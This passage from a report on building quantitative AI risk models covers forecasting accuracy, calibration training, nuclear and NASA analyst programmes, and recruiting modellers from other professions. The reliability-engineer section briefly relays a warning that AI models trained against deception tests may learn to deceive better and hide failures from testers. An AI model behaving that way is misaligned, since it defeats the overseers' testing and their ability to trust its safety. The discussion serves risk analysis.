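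A few organisations clearly do better statistical work than the average benchmark. METR gives confidence intervals for its time horizons, and Epoch AI has tested whether the trend has changed in several measures of AI capability. The UK AI Security Institute employs at least one of Bean's co-authors. These organisations specialise in measuring AI, so the field has some people with strong statistical skills, but they may not be common. Putting an error bar on a test score is also a much narrower skill than estimating the harm an AI system might cause.

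### How well AI experts forecast

The only evidence that has been scored against outcomes comes from forecasts of AI progress. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are known so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results in AI.

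| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

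Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would probably be wrong every time. The evidence in the specialists' favour is therefore closer to what a single question would give, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

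Across all the resolved questions, specialists answering in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The choice of questions somewhat favoured the formulas, because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

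Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to its 84th percentile, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula. A risk modeller may therefore gain more from averaging several people's estimates and comparing them with a trend than from looking for one outstanding expert.

In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't help in deciding whom to trust about catastrophes.

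A newer panel made a similar mistake about AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so few that the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 58 per cent. The forecast was still about five years too slow on the question as written. The same panel has since forecast METR's time horizon for the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, so its members can later be scored on a measure that safety researchers use.

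Most of these experts are not safety researchers either. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The AI 2027 team, which is closer to the safety field, overestimated AI in its scenario for 2025, so the tournament does not show that safety researchers generally underestimate it. The scores are good evidence about AI experts' short-term forecasts, but weak evidence about safety researchers' forecasts and no evidence about anyone's ability to estimate rare harms.

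### What the field has published

Fewer risk models have been published than one would expect if many safety researchers could build them. In late 2025, Jan and Charbel searched the literature with help from an AI model and found fewer than ten papers that modelled catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems. Google Scholar returned 123 results for "AI risk model" and its variants, compared with 2,620 for "AI interpretability" (the study of how AI models work internally) and 10,300 for "AI evaluation".

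Jan and Charbel were arguing that more people should take up risk modelling, so a low number suited their case. The Google Scholar counts are also crude, because a search for that phrase misses work under other names, such as "probabilistic risk assessment", and can pick up papers on using AI to model other risks, such as unpaid loans.

Murray and colleagues give a similar picture. They describe quantitative modelling of AI risk as in its infancy, and their review names nine attempts to quantify it. Four of the nine assign probabilities to the claims in safety cases. Clymer led two of those four, and Righetti wrote or co-wrote two of the other five, so there are fewer experienced teams than papers.

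The best work on the list combines several skills. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose typical cyberattacks. They asked experts which steps took up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI would reduce the resources needed for those steps. This required data analysis, scenario building and elicitation, as well as knowledge of cybersecurity.

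Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and the summer of 2026, based on an AI model's classification of titles and abstracts. Of these, 657 were on interpretability and eight were on strategy and forecasting. Risk modelling had no category of its own. The count excludes reports and blog posts, where much of the work on risk appears.

Researchers may have these skills even though they publish few papers that use them. A researcher who could build a good fault tree may run an experiment instead because a conference is more likely to accept it. Jan and Charbel accept that AI companies may also have unpublished risk models. The EU's AI Office, which receives risk-modelling results under the Code of Practice, may know more about the companies' skills than any outside researcher.

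The count is also a year old, so it leaves out the 2026 papers by Carlucci, Lorenz and Fritz, Jackson and their colleagues. Even with those papers, the body of work is small for a field of more than a thousand people, and a new search would probably find dozens of papers at most.

There is even less of a record of AI safety researchers using expert elicitation. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated what would happen if AI systems sped up AI research. METR ran the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, which also carried out the biosecurity study described earlier, so one specialist organisation accounts for much of the field's experience. Jan and Charbel credit the UK AI Security Institute with a protocol for "Expert Elicitation", but they seem to mean its protocol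 for elicitation from AI models, not from people.

Specialists make mistakes too. After the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its expert panel, readers noticed that it had misreported the answers to one question, and the institute corrected its report. Panel members had predicted a later judgement by other people, not the probability of the event itself. Outside readers also found the errors in the AI 2027 timelines model. This suggests that some people around the field can check a model well, but not that authors in the field routinely do so before publication.

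People who understand both AI and a particular danger may be the hardest to find. Murray and colleagues say they tried AI systems as estimators because such experts are scarce, though they don't say how many they looked for. Their ransomware study also suggests a shortage, since many of its specialists struggled to relate benchmark scores to real attacks, but this was partly because of the benchmarks themselves.

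In the table below, a skill is "common" if most technical safety researchers probably have it, "patchy" if it appears in some groups' work but is missing from much of the rest, and "rare" if only a few teams have publicly demonstrated it. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't support a rating.

| Skill | Rating | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and simulation | Common | Technical degrees; experimental work in machine learning | Moderate |
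| Basic probability | Common | Central to machine-learning training | Moderate |
| Statistical analysis of test results | Patchy | 16% of benchmark papers used it; METR and Epoch AI do so regularly | Moderate, but mostly about other AI researchers |
| Short-term forecasting | Patchy | AI experts matched superforecasters but didn't beat a simple trend | Good for AI experts, weak for safety researchers |
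| Building causal scenarios of harm | Rare | Fewer than ten papers in late 2025 | Moderate |
| Running an expert elicitation | Rare | A few exercises, several by one institute | Weak to moderate |
| Modelling feedback and change over time | Rare | Published models from a few groups, such as Epoch AI and the AI 2027 team | Weak |
| Knowledge of both AI and a field of risk | Rare | Murray and colleagues' remark; difficulties in their ransomware study | Weak |
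| Checking a risk model before publication | Unknown | Outsiders found errors in one prominent model | Very weak |
| Estimating rare harms accurately | Unknown | Too few events to score anyone | None |
| Decision analysis and value of information | Unknown | Seldom part of machine-learning training; no record of researchers' ability | Very weak |

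## Training people to build risk models

Researchers have run large controlled experiments on teaching people to forecast. For the rest of risk modelling, the best guides are the training programmes of the nuclear and space industries. These show what experienced practitioners think a newcomer needs, but not how much the training helps.

### An hour of forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project was a university team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year its volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned the volunteers to a short course or no training, then scored their forecasts over about nine months.

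The course took no more than an hour. It taught people to start from base rates, average independent estimates, adjust a forecast in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases.

| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

In the first year, another 113 people learned to question their assumptions and think through best and worst cases instead. They improved by 11 per cent, so the exact content of the training may not matter much.

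A 10 per cent improvement would take a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that is like picking the right side of a yes-or-no question 76 per cent of the time instead of 72. This gain is small, but good for an hour's work.

The comparison includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so it could be biased if the course affected who kept answering. People who returned stayed in the same group, so the four years are not four independent tests. The results also don't show whether the course would help anyone estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe.

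It is less clear which part of the course worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used, and forecasts based on similar past cases were more accurate than average. But nobody assigned the principles at random, so better forecasters may simply use base rates more. People who updated their forecasts more often were also more accurate, no doubt partly because they took in later news. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself significantly improve accuracy.

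Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years and found that working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also helped. Someone learning to forecast would therefore benefit from finding a few others to compare reasoning with.

### Does calibration carry over to new subjects?

A risk modeller may have to estimate how many criminals will adopt a new tool, but few practice questions on such subjects have known answers. Calibration courses mostly use general-knowledge questions instead, and the evidence that the skill carries over to other subjects is mixed.

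*I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) found that people who were overconfident about general knowledge also tended to be overconfident about what they remembered as eyewitnesses. Feedback on the general knowledge questions reduced overconfidence in the eyewitness task too. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general practice on the harder version of the app modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores. The study was exploratory, and the paper describes the result as a proof of concept.

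Larger experiments showed no benefit even when the subject stayed the same. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two cities was larger and how sure they were. Some learned after each question whether they were right, and others also received a score for their stated confidence. Neither group became better calibrated.

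A study of 70 Canadian intelligence analysts suggests why results differ. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts gave 90 per cent ranges for city populations and answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. They were overconfident in their ranges, which contained the true population only about 56 per cent of the time, averaged over both tests. They were underconfident on the true-or-false questions, answering 78 per cent correctly with an average stated confidence of about 66 per cent.

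After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated, but their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions had grown. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course had mainly taught people to be less confident, which helps only those who were too confident to start with. The study had no control group. Most analysts also took the second test within days, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

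In a risk model, lower confidence can change the expected loss as well as the range around it. In the invoice-fraud simulation, the average loss per fraud is $70,000. If a newly trained analyst doubles the upper limit to $400,000 out of caution, without learning anything new about fraud, the average becomes about $103,000 and the total expected loss rises by almost half.

Trainees should therefore practise on questions close to their future work, in the same format, and check for both overconfidence and underconfidence. Prompt feedback probably matters too. Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are well calibrated, and all quickly find out whether they were right.

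### How nuclear regulators train analysts

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), senior reactor analysts assess the risk from faults that inspectors find at power plants. Under the NRC's *Senior Reactor Analyst Training and Qualification Program* (2023), they have two years to qualify and are expected to start with extensive experience inspecting reactors.

Trainees take nine courses in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and related subjects, including Bayesian inference, system modelling, human error, and the software the NRC uses to build fault trees. NRC's *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2002) lists nine days for probability and statistics alone, though the length may have changed since. Trainees also complete private study tasks with set hours, such as 40 on the principles of risk assessment and 80 on the procedure for judging how serious a fault is.

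In one 24-hour task, trainees compare the plant owner's risk model with the NRC's model of the same plant and a model of a similar plant. They choose a system, check the owner's fault tree for it against the engineering drawings, and compare the models' estimates of the probability that the system fails. If two estimates differ by a factor of ten, the trainees must find out why. For example, one model might give a cooling system a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure and another 1 in 1,000. The trainees would list the smallest combinations of failures that would disable the system in each model, and might find that the first model leaves out a power cut that would stop both pumps.

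Trainees then spend two months at headquarters and two in a regional office, where they carry out real risk evaluations. They must discuss every study task, work task and placement with a qualified analyst. At the end, a board of at least three people, two of them active analysts, reviews their work and questions them. The trainee's immediate supervisor cannot chair the board. The board tests whether the trainee can explain risk clearly as well as calculate it, and sets further work if it finds a gap.

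The NRC uses written standards for other staff too. Under its rules for inspectors (NRC, 2025), a mentor compares a trainee's performance with a standard and records what was acceptable or what needs more practice. This record is more useful than a certificate of attendance because the next supervisor can see what the trainee can do.

### What NASA teaches

NASA's *System Safety* lists courses in probability, fault trees, Bayesian inference, simulation and decision-making, as well as a workshop on the same software that the NRC uses. The training slides by Siriwardana, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, show what a new analyst at one NASA centre learns. In one exercise, the trainee adds up the ways a system of tanks, valves and a pump can fail:

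| Cause of failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tank | 0.1 in a million |
| Either of two check valves | 2 in a million |
| Any of four pairs of valves | 4 in a million |
| Pump | 10 in a million |
| **Total** | **16.1 in a million** |

The pump causes 62 per cent of the risk, so it is the first part to improve. The probability of losing both valves in a pair is calculated as 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million, which assumes that they fail independently. A later lesson covers failures with a shared cause. If 5 per cent of valve failures also disabled the other valve in the pair, the probability of losing both would be about 50 in a million.

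Siriwardana also teaches a rule of thumb for how uncertain an estimate should be, based on its source. The analyst divides and multiplies the median by an "error factor" to get the two ends of a 90 per cent range. The factor is 3 for data on the same component in another launch vehicle, 10 for a non-expert's judgement with a record of how the person reached it, and 15 for a non-expert's judgement without one. If the median is 1 in 1,000, a factor of 3 gives a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 333, and a factor of 15 gives a range from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 67.

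AI risk modellers could adopt a similar rule, with records of the same kind of attack at one end and unexplained guesses at the other. The factors come from engineering, so modellers would need to choose new ones and test them against outcomes.

Both industries train other staff as well as the people who build models. NASA's *Re-Focus on Risk with New Risk Management SATERN Courses* (2025) describes courses meant to give engineers, analysts and managers a shared language for risk. EPRI's *PRA Workforce Development* lists skills separately for the engineers who maintain a plant's risk model and those who apply it. Both lists include fault trees, calculation and uncertainty. After half a century of nuclear risk assessment, EPRI's *Curriculum Summary* still marks some topics as awaiting a course.

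AI safety could copy the supervised practice and the independent board fairly directly. Comparing two models of the same system would be harder, because few AI risks have two published models.

### AI safety fellowships

Many people enter AI safety through short research fellowships. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a three-month fellowship, described in *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Each fellow has a supervisor, spends two weeks exploring the field and then works on one project. The programme includes weekly seminars and workshops on research skills, but the description mentions no course in probability, expert elicitation or risk modelling. GovAI lists risk management, threat modelling, AI economics and forecasting among its team's areas of expertise, so a fellow could probably learn some risk modelling by choosing it as a project.

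ERA (2026) offers a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge with tracks in technical safety, governance and a combination of the two. Its announcement does not include a syllabus.

MATS, one of the best-known technical programmes, pairs fellows with experienced researchers. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about what such programmes should teach. Their recommendations included more exposure to forecasting, the economics of computing power and first-principles modelling of AI development. This suggests they thought newcomers knew too little about these subjects, though the interviews didn't test newcomers' knowledge.

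The known results are about participants' careers, and a job in AI safety doesn't show that someone can build a fault tree. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS says that 80 per cent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and 10 per cent founded organisations. MATS is unusually prestigious, so other programmes may do less well. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and the people they choose might have found such work anyway.

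A programme could measure its effect on skills by choosing at random among applicants close to the cut-off. A year later, it would give both the accepted and rejected applicants from this group the same faulty risk model to check.

Short courses can also help newcomers learn about AI. In an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders in the field, several thought that a fellowship or an introductory course from the training organisation BlueDot could be enough to prepare talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, for jobs other than technical research (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*).

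A course in forecasting or the economics of AI would teach only part of risk modelling. Before signing up, a learner could ask whether the teachers score participants' forecasts, and whether participants finish with a model that someone else has checked.

### Too few supervisors

Newcomers need experienced people to correct their work, but MATS Research's interviewees described a shortage of such people. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so even organisations with money to spend can't take on many juniors. They prefer to hire people who need little supervision, which leaves juniors with fewer places to gain experience.

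Employers told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials, while others wanted four-week trials so they could screen four or five times as many candidates. A shorter trial might help an employer choose whom to hire, but it leaves less time for teaching.

The interviews summarise impressions, mostly about technical research, and MATS would benefit from a case for more training. The 80,000 Hours survey doesn't confirm the shortage. According to Barnes, its respondents found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. However, the survey asked about job applicants, so it could have missed a shortage of supervisors if organisations don't advertise for them. *Talent Constraints in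 AI Safety* reports a scarcity of senior researchers and research managers, but relies partly on the MATS interviews.

The shortage of supervisors is probably worse in risk modelling, where few people have published. If 30 people could supervise projects, and each took two trainees at a time, twice a year, they could train 120 people a year, about one in 20 of the fellows expected to finish programmes in 2026. Training programmes should therefore reserve these supervisors for work that nobody else can check.

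### What AI tools change

An AI coding tool can now write a Monte Carlo simulation quickly, but the user still has to know whether the result is right. MATS Research heard that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and have the tool correct it, while juniors often accept it and end up with programs that someone must rewrite. These were impressions of software engineering, but the same problem arises with risk models, whose errors can be harder to see.

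Suppose a tool writes the invoice-fraud simulation but draws the number of groups, the chance of payment and the loss per fraud separately for the totals with and without AI. The program runs, and both average losses are correct. But errors in the shared inputs no longer cancel, so the 90 per cent range for the uplift widens from about 3–14 times to roughly 1–40 times. A reader would wrongly conclude that AI might make no difference. Testing the program with identical inputs for both cases would reveal the mistake, because the uplift should then be exactly 1 in every run.

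Other mistakes are in the model rather than the code. A tool can correctly implement a model that counts the same obstacle twice, or that treats a share of security alerts as a share of attacks. To catch these mistakes, someone has to understand conditional probability and check the original data.

Learning the commands of a particular programming language is less useful than it was. It is more useful to be able to define the question, predict roughly what the answer should be, invent tests with known answers, and trace each number to its source. The people MATS Research interviewed expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more demand for judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

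Skipping straight to judgement is a problem because today's senior engineers presumably developed theirs by writing and repairing a lot of code. Someone who has never built a model by hand may not know where models tend to go wrong. A reasonable compromise is to build one small model without help, then use AI tools for later ones.

AI tools can also do some of a supervisor's work. A learner could ask one to plant five errors in a working model and keep a hidden list of them. The learner would then try to find all five. The tool may plant errors that are too obvious or list them incorrectly, but the exercise is very easy to repeat.

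### A proposed learning sequence

Nobody has tested the sequence proposed below as a whole, but parts of it have support from the forecasting experiments or precedents in nuclear training. A learner should start the forecasts immediately and continue with the later stages while waiting for the results.

| Stage | Product | Test of competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scored forecasts | 50 yes-or-no forecasts and 50 ranges on AI or a chosen field of risk, with reasons | Beats a simple base rate or trend; 41 to 49 of the 90 per cent ranges contain the true value |
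| 2. A rebuilt model | A working copy of a published model, made from its written description | Explains every large difference from the original and finds known errors unaided |
| 3. A sensitivity analysis | One page on which inputs matter and what to measure next | Correctly predicts how the ranking changes when the question changes |
| 4. A small elicitation | Estimates and reasons from about five people | Discovers a question that the participants understood in different ways |
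| 5. A model for a real user | A model, a list of its assumptions and a one-page summary for a named decision-maker | An outside reviewer reproduces the main result, and a board questions the learner |

**Stage 1.** Forecasting next month's benchmark scores or ransomware reports gives quick feedback on relevant subjects. Metaculus offers free forecasting questions and tutorials. Muir (2019) describes a free app with thousands of general knowledge questions for extra practice, and the *List of Probability Calibration Exercises* links to others. Some links may be out of date. For example, by June 2024 Open Philanthropy had stopped actively maintaining the app announced in *New web app for calibration training* (Muehlhauser, 2018).

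A perfectly calibrated person would pass the test for ranges about 97 per cent of the time. Someone like the Canadian analysts, whose ranges contained the truth 56 per cent of the time, would get about 28 out of 50 and fail. But someone whose ranges contained the truth 80 per cent of the time would pass more than four times in ten, so a pass rules out only serious overconfidence. Learners can also compare their scores with those of the best AI systems, which now forecast about as well as professionals.

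NASA's example of tanks and valves is a good warm-up for stage 2, since it takes minutes and has a known answer. The original AI 2027 timelines model suits the main exercise because outside critics have published the errors they found in it. The learner would rebuild the model from its description, compare the result with the original code, and only then read the critique. An AI tool may have been trained on the critique, so the learner shouldn't ask it to find the errors.

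The NRC's factor of ten is a sensible limit for differences between separate models, but a learner's copy of a model should match the original much more closely. If it doesn't, either the learner has made a mistake or the original's description leaves something out, and the learner should explain which in the write-up.

In stage 3, before running the analysis, the learner writes down the three inputs they expect to matter most. A colleague then changes the question, for example from the total loss in the invoice-fraud model to how many times larger AI makes that loss. A learner who ranks the inputs the same way for both questions has run the program without understanding it. A spreadsheet is enough for a small model, and larger ones can be built in Python, which is free. NRC's *Training Courses* includes free guidance on uncertainty in risk assessment.

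In stage 4, the learner asks five people to estimate four quantities, two of which will be known within a month, using the same four steps as SaferAI's experts. The participants can be colleagues, because the aim is to practise asking questions and recording reasons. Someone else secretly rewrites one question to make it ambiguous, like the ransom question that misled the simulated experts. The learner passes by finding the ambiguity from the participants' written reasons before combining the answers. Five people's answers to the two questions that can be checked are far too few to judge their accuracy.

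**Stage 5.** The user should be someone with a real choice to make, such as a hospital group that can afford only one of two safeguards. Before building anything, the learner asks what result would change that choice. If none would, the learner needs a different user or question.

A board like the NRC's would include two experienced modellers and a chair who isn't the learner's supervisor. Most of the expert time goes into this stage, because learners can get feedback from published results, outcomes and colleagues in the other stages. An experienced modeller who spends 15 hours on each learner at this stage, instead of three hours a week for 12 weeks, can help more than twice as many people.

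### Two starting points

A machine-learning researcher can write the code for the second and third stages in a few days, and should spend the time saved on the fourth. They may find it strange to rely on five people's judgement, and may be tempted to replace it with a more complicated program. NASA's free *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* can introduce them to methods designed for systems with few recorded failures. For the final stage, they should work with someone who knows the area of risk, such as a hospital security manager, and let that person reject scenarios that make no sense.

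A policy analyst might begin with conditional probability and simple fault trees. *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (Calley and Beck, 2004) is a three-day introductory course from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its slides are free. Idaho National Laboratory has a longer overview that points to more specialised courses. Both use nuclear examples, so the analyst should redraw one or two as cyberattacks to check that they understand the method.

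The analyst can then have an AI tool write the code for the second stage, but should work through one complete run by hand to check that the program gives the same answer. EPRI's lists suggest that people who only apply models still need to understand fault trees and uncertainty, so leaving all the calculation to others would be a mistake. An analyst who never intends to build models could replace the final stage with a written review of someone else's model, addressed to an official about to rely on that model.

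## Recruiting modellers from other professions

Newcomers to risk modelling need experienced supervisors, and AI safety has few. Engineering firms, insurers and health agencies employ people who build risk models, so hiring some of them could be quicker than training everyone from scratch. But each profession has habits that work well in its own field and can mislead people who apply them to AI.

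| Profession | Can do at once | Habit that may mislead | Must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineers | Fault trees; failure analysis; safety limits | Expecting a stable system with a long failure record | How AI models change between versions and behave under test |
| Actuaries and catastrophe modellers | Loss distributions; rare, expensive events | Trusting past claims; treating losses as independent | Where companies use AI, and which of them share a model |
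| Health economists | Simulation; value of information; comparing options | Expecting an agreed unit of benefit and a price for it | How AI systems could cause harm |
| Decision analysts | Defining a choice; eliciting estimates and preferences | Expecting one decision-maker | Who can release, restrict or withdraw an AI model |
| Epidemic modellers | Feedback and delay; simulation; urgent work for officials | Expecting regular case counts | How attackers and companies react to safeguards |

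### Reliability engineers

A former ExxonMobil engineer now writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, the engineer places AI on a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by probability and severity, usually to the nearest factor of ten. In well-run refineries, managers routinely accept at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. For the probability of human extinction from AI, the engineer uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question's wording.

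Engineers also report residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5 per cent, the two together would leave a risk of 1 in 20,000 at best. The physicist Arthur Compton had decided to leave the atomic bomb project if the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere reached 3 in a million, and 1 in 20,000 is still about 17 times that.

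The method carries over to AI here, but the probabilities come from a survey and rough judgement, whereas a refinery's often come from a long formal process. The engineer acknowledges that the survey figure covers the whole field, while a risk matrix normally shows the annual risk from one source. Multiplying the two reductions also assumes that they work independently, but both would fail together if the ban collapsed and companies then raced ahead without finishing their alignment research.

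The distinction between evident and hidden failures is more useful. Operators notice an evident failure in normal work, but a hidden one, such as a stuck valve that only has to close in an emergency, can go unnoticed for months. If 10 per cent of such valves stick each year and engineers test them annually, about 5 per cent are stuck at any moment. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4 per cent.

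This calculation works because a valve behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency, but an AI model may not. MIRI's engineer warns that developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may also be training it to deceive better, and so turning evident failures into hidden ones. Testing the model more often would then make it look safer without reducing the risk.

Engineers are also used to learning from the records of many identical parts. A thousand copies of one AI model provide much weaker evidence than a thousand valves, because the copies share the same flaws and could all fail together when someone discovers an input that triggers one of those flaws.

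### Actuaries and catastrophe modellers

Actuaries calculate insurance premiums, mostly from past claims. A Society of Actuaries essay on climate risk calls their traditional tools backward-looking, because the tools assume that the future will resemble a weighted average of the past. If claims double each year from 10 to 20 to 40, the average is about 23, but next year's figure will be 80. Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data come in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that this will not work for the most advanced AI, because the risk will keep changing faster than the data come in.

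Assuming that losses are independent can be even more costly. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies instead rely on the same AI model, so that one flaw would hit them all, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion about once in 100 years.

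Catastrophe modellers, who estimate insured losses from events such as hurricanes, already have methods for losses that occur together. One is the probable maximum loss, such as the amount that losses have a 1 per cent chance of exceeding in a year. Another is the copula, a function that makes extreme losses tend to coincide in a model without changing each loss's own distribution. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), these methods suit AI, but no records exist for estimating how strongly AI losses are correlated. Modellers have to use a figure from something similar, such as cloud computing outages.

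*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) borrows carefully from other fields, using loss records from cyberattacks and software failures to check how large a loss from an AI agent might be, but not to estimate how often one would happen. Bradley (2024) argues in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that even for familiar catastrophes, current pricing methods leave out the ambiguity caused by scarce data on extreme events.

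*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how well insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. Life insurers, who model pandemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers price recognised risks fairly well but fail badly on those they have not thought of.

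The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, insurers who ignored the risk would still have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years. Trout also notes that many cyber policies help to stay profitable by excluding or capping catastrophic losses. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. AI safety groups could reasonably hire catastrophe modellers to estimate losses from known kinds of attack, but should not rely on them to discover new ones.

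Actuaries would also have to learn where their customers use AI. The Actuary Magazine's *Insights* advises them to look beyond chatbots to software development. It cites an industry report in which code changes per developer rose by about 20 per cent in a year and incidents per change by 23.5 per cent. Together, these increases imply about 48 per cent more incidents per developer. The figures don't prove that AI was the cause. An insurer could still be exposed to such incidents through a customer that sells no AI products.

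Some people with this kind of background have already moved into AI risk work. BlueDot Stories' *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?* features Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz, who left jobs as quantitative analysts at Bank of America to found Exona Labs, which helps insurers price AI risks. BlueDot's incubator supported the company. Peter Bärnreuther, whom Deighan and Diesinger (2025) interviewed in *Insuring Non-Determinism*, studied physics and economics, worked in risk management at Accenture and now insures AI at Munich Re. All three work in insurance, where customers pay for risk models, so their careers are little evidence of how easily an actuary could join an AI safety group.

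### Health economists and decision analysts

Health economists compare the costs and benefits of treatments, often for regulators. Bates, a health economist, reanalysed Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe without first completing a fellowship or finding a job in AI safety. Writing as Froolow, Bates recalls finding the online forum that hosts debates about AI risk only because a blog had mentioned an essay contest. The reanalysis later won $25,000, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

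Bates also challenged the structure of Carlsmith's model, as health economists routinely do with one another's work. The model has no dates, so it can't represent a race between an AI catastrophe and the discovery of a way to control AI reliably. In Bates's survey, the median date was between 2054 and 2057 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always arrive too late, although about a fifth of the respondents expected it to come first. When Bates simulated the race thousands of times with dates drawn from the survey, the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

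Some of that fall doesn't reflect greater safety, because in some runs another disaster happened first. The model also treats the solution as a single event that removes all the risk. Bates, who claims no expertise in AI, took the idea of the race from AI researchers and asked specialists to improve this part of the model. The exercise shows how a health economist can build on the work of AI researchers, in this case by estimating how much timing matters after they had noticed that it did.

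Health economists also have standard answers to problems that AI risk modellers still struggle with. For correlated inputs, Froolow recommends the Cholesky decomposition, a way of turning independent random draws into correlated ones. With two inputs and a correlation of 0.8, the program draws two independent numbers, *x* and *y*, from a standard bell curve. It uses *x* for the first input and 0.8*x* + 0.6*y* for the second, then converts both to the right scale. The modeller still has to estimate the correlation, and SaferAI said it left such links out of its cyber models because a poor estimate might do more harm than good.

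Another strength is knowing when to stop collecting evidence. Froolow cites a study that found further research on streptokinase, a heart attack drug, had very little value by the time several large trials began. Without those trials, health services could have adopted the drug about five years earlier.

But health economists usually work with an agreed unit, the quality-adjusted life year, and a limit on what one should cost. If a treatment costs £40,000 and adds two such years, it costs £20,000 per year, which is within a limit of £30,000. Froolow points out that one new method of allowing for risk needs such a limit, and that charity evaluators don't have one. AI safety doesn't have one either, so a health economist who joins the field must help decision-makers compare options without one.

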